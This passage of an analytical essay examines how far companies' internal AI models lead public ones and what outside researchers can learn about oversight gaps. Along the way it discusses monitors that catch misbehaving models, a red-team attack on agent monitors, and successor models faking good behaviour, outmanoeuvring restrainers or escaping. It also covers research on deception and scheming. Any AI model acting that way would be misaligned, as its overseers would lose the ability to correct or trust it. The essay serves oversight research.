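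Securities law is the one reason not to publish that applies more to a number than to a method. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and had to be careful about what it published during a quiet period that lasted until 14 December. American law also lets investors sue over important omissions from the document a company files before selling its shares. If Anthropic released a striking figure weeks later, investors could ask why that document had left it out, and could then challenge each choice in the calculation. The risk is hard to assess from outside, but it could explain a few weeks of silence. It doesn't justify permanent secrecy, since Microsoft published its score despite having been publicly traded for decades.

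A company may also find the figure embarrassing. If its best internal model were a year ahead of anything an outsider could test, regulators might ask who was checking it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that confidential reporting can protect a company from bad publicity but not from a regulator who dislikes what the report contains. That scrutiny is a drawback for the company, but it is a large part of why everyone else would want disclosure.

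The case for secrecy is therefore fairly strong for methods but fairly weak for the size of the lead. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report roughly followed this distinction.

### A list of what to disclose

An outsider needs more than one number, however well chosen, to judge whether oversight works. Charnock and colleagues tried to list the other information needed in a framework presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The framework covers the capabilities of models deployed internally, how staff use them, the safeguards around them, and the rules and procedures that govern them.

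Charnock and colleagues want companies to explain how each internal model is related to the ones on sale, for example whether it belongs to the same family or is a fine-tuned variant. Companies would also describe broadly how its abilities differ from those of public models, and report its scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, such as SWE-Bench Pro and RE-Bench (a set of research engineering tasks). Outsiders could then notice a jump in capability before the model is released, or even if it never is. But news of a new model family could reveal a company's plans to competitors. To reduce this risk, Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay.

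Benchmark scores reflect training after pretraining, so they cover much of what log-perplexity misses. But Charnock and colleagues warn that both benchmarks may be approaching saturation for the best models. If a released model scored 95% and an internal one 97%, readers couldn't tell whether the internal model was only slightly better or the benchmark was too easy to show a larger gap. Reporting both log-perplexity and benchmark scores would help because they have different weaknesses.

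The questions about use are less obviously connected to capability, but they matter as much for oversight. Companies would say what tasks internal models do, how long the models usually work without human direction, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and what the methods of review are. From the answers, an outsider could learn whether the overseer is a person, an older model or a copy of the model under review, which she has to know before she can work out which gap to measure. The answers could also expose a company's private workflows. Charnock and colleagues think a general summary would avoid most of this, and they are probably right, since a competitor would learn very little about how to build the model from "a copy of the same model reviews every change".

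Safeguards are harder to publish safely, because a detailed description of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish the training methods that shape a model's behaviour from the systems that catch it misbehaving. Companies can usually describe the training in public, but should share the details of the monitors only with people they trust. With this kind of access, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

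The governance questions cover which uses a company forbids, who has access to the models, and how staff can report problems. Publishing the answers could show outsiders whether anyone is in a position to stop a dangerous use. But a company that has to publish unfavourable findings may look less hard for them. It may also point to a competitor's weaker rules as proof that its own are good enough.

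Charnock and colleagues accept that companies won't answer everything, so they pick four questions to put first:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- Broadly, how do the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards are in place for internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

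The framework's second question has companies describe their internal lead in words. A company could answer that its internal model is "moderately stronger at coding," which would tell outsiders little. The framework would be more useful to oversight researchers if the answer also gave scores for the best internal model and the best released model on a named test, run the same way for both. If a model does the reviewing, the answer should include its score too. Companies already have most of these numbers. Charnock and colleagues note that running RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro is standard practice for new releases.

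Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report on internal models to a section in the document that accompanies each release, because models that are never released would otherwise go unreported. Companies would update the report every 90 days or whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, whichever comes first. At roughly 30 index points a year, the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a company's best model could improve by about seven points in 90 days, so the requirement to report significant changes would have to work well. Charnock and colleagues leave the exact triggers to future research. They also recognise that each company decides for itself which changes are significant, and that frequent updates could tempt companies to rush the reports.

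The framework's main weakness is verification. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate the risks from its internal models if nobody outside can check. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because others can later hold a published report against them. This argument is more convincing for claims that outsiders can eventually test. If a company claims that its internal model is two points ahead and then releases the model, outsiders can compare the claim with their own results. If the model is never released, the claim may never be tested, and an understated lead would attract less scrutiny.

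### Releasing models sooner

A company can also shrink its internal lead by releasing its best model earlier. Outsiders would then have the model itself, which is better than a figure for the gap. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on a blog of the AI Futures Project (the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*), tentatively recommends against delaying a model's release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

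The argument is that when a company uses its internal model for AI research, that model shapes the goals of its successor. If the internal model has goals that nobody intended, or serves only a handful of people, its successor may too. By the time the company considers releasing the successor, that model may be able to fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to restrain it, or escape. A safety check that happens only before release would then come too late. Delaying release also gives the public less time to understand what AI can do and concentrates the strongest models in fewer hands.

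Delays also deprive outside safety researchers of better models to study and better assistants for their work. With an earlier release, an outside oversight researcher could run the overseen model herself instead of an older substitute. She could test whether the company's claims about its reviewer are correct, or whether a published experiment still works at the new level of capability.

In a footnote, the post goes further, recommending that companies publicly release any model that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using it for that research. This would reverse the usual order and end the internal lead before the company relied on the model for its most sensitive work. Internal use might help a company find out whether a model is safe, but the post favors starting in lower-stakes settings.

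Earlier release would not narrow the oversight gap, since the company's reviewer doesn't improve when the model goes on sale. It also would not remove the company's elicitation gains. It could even make the gap grow faster, because other developers could use the released model for their own AI research or train cheaper models on its answers. The post describes this as plausibly the biggest drawback of its proposal. One remedy it mentions is to block the public version from helping with frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do. But outsiders then couldn't test the model on the research tasks that matter most for oversight inside the company.

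The case for holding a model back is strongest when the danger comes from its users. Delaney and Acharya see the time between internal use and release as a possible "adaptation buffer", during which cybersecurity firms could use the new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get access to anything similar. The AI Futures post suggests that attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders with biological weapons than in cybersecurity, but also that companies can more easily train a model to refuse dangerous biological requests without hampering defenders.

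The post accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It describes the effect over the following years as uncertain, but expects delay to do more harm than good in the long run, because society would be less prepared when a much stronger model arrived. It also judges the risk of catastrophe from models like Claude Mythos to be quite low, and says Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

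That assessment now looks harder to defend. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and by September OpenAI had classified its newly released Astra as a critical cybersecurity risk. Neither event settles the argument, though. Keeping the models internal did not prevent the attack, and a company that judges a model too dangerous for customers also has to explain why its own staff can safely use it every day.

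Some laws may make this problem worse. Duties that begin at release, such as the transparency report under California's SB 53, add a small burden to releasing a model but not to using it internally. The AI Futures post suggests, with little confidence, that such policies may do more harm than good. The regular reports that Charnock and colleagues propose would avoid this side effect, because a company would have to produce them whether or not it released the model. Governments can also widen the gap directly, as the United States did in 2026 when it put export controls on Claude Fable and restricted the release of GPT-5.6.

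Companies could also give a model to selected outsiders. According to the AI Futures post, this would probably lose most of the benefits of a public release, because it does little to show society what AI can do. But oversight research needs much less than a public release. A few dozen researchers with access to both the overseen model and its overseer could measure the gap on their own tasks and repeat each other's measurements. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview to cybersecurity partners suggests that this is feasible. Oversight researchers would need somewhat more than those partners, including enough computation to run the models as the company does and, for some experiments, permission to fine-tune them.

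## What can outside researchers establish without knowing the gap?

Most outside researchers will not get that kind of access soon. In the meantime, they can prove results that hold for gaps up to a stated size, create their own gaps, experiment on models they can download, and reason from what companies make public.

### Results with the gap as a condition

A theorist who doesn't know the gap can write it into her result as a condition. Suppose that, in the Elo model of Engels and colleagues, both slopes are 1 and the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of the same general rating. If the overseen model is s points above the overseer, the overseer's odds of winning are 10^((400 − s)/400). A 70% chance of success requires odds of at least 0.7/0.3, so

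s ≤ 400 − 400 × log10(0.7/0.3) ≈ 253

The theorist can publish this without knowing anything secret. A company, or an evaluator with access, can then complete the argument by saying whether every step in the chain of overseers is at most 253 points.

A 70% target is low for a safety measure, and the condition quickly becomes severe as the target rises. The last column shows the results if each general point gives the overseen model two points of skill at the game, with the 400-point advantage measured at the overseer's own rating.

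| Required chance per step | Largest step, slope 1 | Largest step, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 200 |
| 70% | 253 | 126 |
| 80% | 159 | 80 |
| 90% | 18 | 9 |
| 95% | Overseer must be 112 points ahead | Overseer must be 56 points ahead |

For oversight to succeed 95% of the time, the overseer has to be stronger than the model it oversees, but scalable oversight is meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger models. A chain of overseers doesn't avoid the problem. Three 253-point steps cover about 758 points, but if the steps are independent, all three succeed only 34% of the time.

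A yes-or-no answer about whether the gap exceeds a threshold reveals much less than a score, so a company might be more willing to provide it. But if outsiders know that the gap is between 0 and 800 points, the answers to five well-chosen questions would narrow it to a 25-point range. A company that wants to keep the gap private would probably answer only one or two, and theorists would have to agree on which thresholds to ask about.

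A yes is informative only if whoever gives it measures both models on the theorist's scale and runs both at full strength. Suppose an evaluator tests the overseen model in a basic harness, finds a step of 253 points and says yes, but the company's engineers can get another 100 points out of the same model with their own tools. If those tools wouldn't improve the overseer, the real step is 353 points and the chance that oversight succeeds is 57%.

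The theorist still has to estimate the slopes and the 400-point advantage from released models. An evaluator could avoid relying on these estimates by having the actual overseer and overseen model play the game, then reporting only whether the overseer won at least 70% of the time. This test needs no rating scale, but it does require an overseen model that tries as hard as it can to deceive, which prompting alone may not produce.

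Some conditions depend on the order of capabilities rather than the size of the gap. The theory in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* assumes that accuracy rises with capability and that the judge is less capable than the stronger of its two AI advisers or, in a stricter version, than both. A company could confirm that order without measuring the gap precisely. But the theory also assumes that the judge almost always accepts an answer when both advisers agree on it, so the judge will almost always accept a wrong answer if both advisers give it.

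### Sandwiching: a gap made on purpose

Experimenters can create a capability gap by choosing overseers who are worse at a task than the model. In sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, these non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting experts. Experts who are better than the model then check the result. The non-experts are in much the same position as people overseeing a superhuman system, except that someone can check their work.

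Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version using multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of experts. One group answered exam questions on school, university and professional subjects. The other had five minutes per question to answer questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, too little time to read them. Participants could question a 52-billion-parameter assistant however they liked.

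| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with an unreliable model did better than the model and better than they had done alone. The table also shows how wide the gap was on each task, which no company has disclosed for its internal overseers.

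The gap depended heavily on who took part. Without help, one person in each group of five scored far above the others (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories) and beat the model. Bowman and colleagues removed both people from the results because there was no gap to study in their case. The researchers acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where the model's help does no good.

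Other features of the experiment make it easier than real oversight. The people reading stories were able to check the model's claims and needed only another half hour of reading to do so. Extra time may not help an overseer who cannot follow the work at all. The assistant also usually accepted participants' corrections, sometimes too readily. One of their best tactics was to reset the conversation and ask about each possible answer separately, looking for inconsistencies. But a model trained to mislead them might give the same false answer every time.

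Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Even so, when the exam group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

A reader of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, the post in which Cotra made her proposal, objected in a comment that this kind of work tends to produce things that look good to human supervisors but aren't. The experts in a sandwiching experiment are there to catch this problem. The objection is stronger when the method is used afterwards, without experts.

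The design also needs someone who can judge the model's work, which gets harder as models improve, but researchers can still find suitable tasks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model as it writes a requirements document, and an expert assesses how well the result matches what the user wanted. In mathematics, a Lean checker can sometimes replace the expert. Researchers cannot complete the experiment on tasks that neither an expert nor a checker can judge, and scalable oversight matters most for those tasks.

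### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Outsiders can fine-tune such a model to deceive, remove its safeguards, study its internal workings and rerun the same version years later. They can do few of these things with a closed model, even one they can pay to use.

The drawback of open-weight models is that they are less capable. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best released closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Both figures matter because progress comes in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, leaving Kimi nearly eight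 points behind the best released closed model. The scores are also uncertain enough that the confidence intervals for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap.

A company's internal lead adds to those 8 points. With a lead of 1.5 points, like Model 2's over Mythos 5, the best open-weight model would be about 9.5 points behind the internal one. With a lead of 8 points, like Mythos Preview's in the spring, it would be about 16 points behind. These sums are rough because they combine Epoch AI's index with Anthropic's, and because Epoch AI compares open models with the best closed model from any company. The company's elicitation gains could widen the gap further.

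Outside researchers can reproduce the oversight gap, but only between weaker models. If OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8, oversees Kimi K2.6, the gap is about 11 points. Researchers can fine-tune both models. Whether their results apply to stronger models depends on whether the models' absolute capability matters as well as the gap.

In the Elo model, the general capability level doesn't matter for a given gap if both slopes are equal and neither model has reached a flat stretch. If the slope is 1 for the overseer and 2 for the overseen model, raising both by 100 general points leaves the general gap unchanged but puts the overseer another 100 points behind at the game, which lowers an even chance of success to 36%.

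Experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether results carry over between models. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude agents looked for training methods to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. This is encouraging, but the gap between a small open-weight model and many of the models companies need to oversee is probably much larger.

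In one case, a method developed on small open-weight models failed to transfer to a production model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on weak-to-strong generalisation with two small open-weight models. On a test of which chatbot answers people prefer, the agents reached a performance gap recovered of 0.97 in 800 agent-hours, compared with 0.23 for two of the researchers, who had spent a week tuning earlier methods. But when the team tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

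The method uses the strong model's own preferences between two answers to correct the weak model's labels, and on the production data those preferences were too faint to be useful. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit the preferences properly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. Either way, the method relied on the small models having preferences clear enough to use, and nobody could have known from those models alone whether Sonnet 4 would too.

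A result is more likely to carry over to more capable models if the overseer's job doesn't change when the overseen model improves. In *FormalJudge*, for example, a 7-billion-parameter judge paired with a mechanical solver detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents far more accurately than the best ordinary AI judge did. Larger agents fooled ordinary judges with more convincing fake files and more coherent invented reasoning. The solver-based method should keep working against stronger agents as long as they cannot also falsify the facts the judge extracts.

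Stand-ins can differ from closed models in more than capability. On the alignment test in *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41, and the nine lowest-scoring of the 24 models were all open. An open-weight stand-in may therefore misbehave more often than the company's model, or in cruder ways that are easier to catch. Overseers vary too. Wang found that AI judges of about the same size but from different developers ended up accepting wrong answers at very different rates.

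In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose that any company releasing a frontier model should also have to release a small "analog" of it, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, as a better stand-in. The company would train the analog on the same data, distil the large model into it and publish it within one to three months of the large model's deployment. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost about $93,000.

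Unlike an unrelated open-weight model, an analog would be trained similarly to the company's model. But in the transfer experiments the paper describes in most detail, the source models have at most 3 billion parameters and the target models at most 8 billion, far below frontier scale. Upadhyay and colleagues also credit Burns and colleagues with recovering over 90% of GPT-4's performance on standard benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the original study's much more mixed results. Because the duty begins when a company releases a frontier model, it would produce no analog of a model like Anthropic's Model 2.

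Outside researchers can't test an oversight method on an unreleased model, but they can test whether they can predict how well the method will work on a more capable released one. A researcher could develop a method on open-weight models, write down how well she expects it to work on the best released closed model, which is about 8 points ahead, and then try it. If her prediction is badly wrong, she has little reason to trust a similar prediction about an internal model that is further ahead. If it is right, she has some evidence about how the method would work on a model another 8 points ahead, though that evidence is weaker if the internal model was trained differently.

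### What a public feat can and cannot show

Published results from an internal model, such as the proofs OpenAI released in October, give outsiders a lower bound on what the model can do. Such results are difficult to put on a common scale. For example, Epoch AI's table of models lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, dated 8 May 2026 and marked as unreleased, without an index score.

If outsiders know who the overseer is, a lower bound on the overseen model's capability also gives them a lower bound on the oversight gap. This bound can refute a company's claim that the 253-point condition holds. For example, a published result that puts the model at least 300 points above its overseer shows that the condition fails. Published results can't confirm the claim, however many there are, because the model may be able to do more than they show.

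A company's silence doesn't put an upper bound on the gap. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an outsider who took its silence as evidence of a small lead would have been wrong by about eight index points. A published report that a model failed at a task isn't much better evidence of its limits, because the company may not have found the best way to run the model. Bowman and colleagues suspected that their own assistant had a good deal of useful information that direct questions did not bring out.

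If outsiders estimate the maximum capability of a company's internal models from its chips and electricity, their estimate could be far too low. Large training runs need both, and outsiders can partly count them, but METR found that growth in training computation does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration.

Past gaps give a rough idea of how large the current one could plausibly be. After a company releases a model, outsiders can estimate its lead at the time staff began using it by testing it against the best model then on sale. These estimates would leave out models that were never released and would offer little evidence about a sudden breakthrough.

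### Leaving the number to company researchers

Researchers inside a company can measure both the overseer and the overseen model. They could apply a theorem or a curve from an outside paper to their own gap without disclosing it. Theory in other fields is often used this way. An engineer can use a published formula for the strength of a beam without disclosing which bridge she is building.

Anthropic has shown that insiders can run experiments with models whose capability gap they know. It had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to correct misbehaviour in an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores higher on Epoch AI's index. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best method had closed 65% of the distance between the early version's alignment score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%.

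This division of labour suits much of the theory, and it gives outsiders a good reason to publish how a method performs over a range of gaps instead of for one pair of models. But someone inside the company has to do the calculation for the actual gap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that there is no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's automatic code reviewer might be an exception if "protocol" is defined broadly. For debate and most other schemes that outsiders study, there is no public sign that any company has done this calculation and acted on the result.

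Outsiders also need to be able to check the answer. Anthropic published the software for its experiments, so others can repeat the work on open-weight models. They can't repeat the test on Opus 4.8, because Sonnet 5 was correcting an early version of that model and customers can use only the finished one.

Independent readers can find mistakes unrelated to the size of the gap. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model is not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). The argument relies partly on the assumption that ordinary human oversight would force a scheming model to be as stealthy as the most capable people.

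The review objects that DeepMind describes this oversight only abstractly and asserts that it works without demonstrating it. AI systems can produce more than people can review, and commercial pressure favours weaker checks. DeepMind itself had noted that a model with superhuman coding ability could get past human reviewers without much stealth. A company researcher could have known the exact capability gap and still not questioned the assumption that this oversight works.

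Secrecy probably does more harm when outsiders choose what to work on. A group with two years of funding might have to choose between a method that handles 100-point gaps very well and one that handles 600-point gaps poorly, but better than any alternative. If it chooses the first and the real gap is 600 points, a company researcher can discover the mismatch in minutes, after the group has spent two years on the method. In the example with the 400-point advantage, the chance of success at 600 points is 24%.

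A yes or no to the 253-point question, rather than the exact figure, would usually be enough for the group to avoid this mistake. Without an answer, the group can test each method early at several gaps, including some much wider than it expects, and drop the methods that fail as soon as the gap grows.
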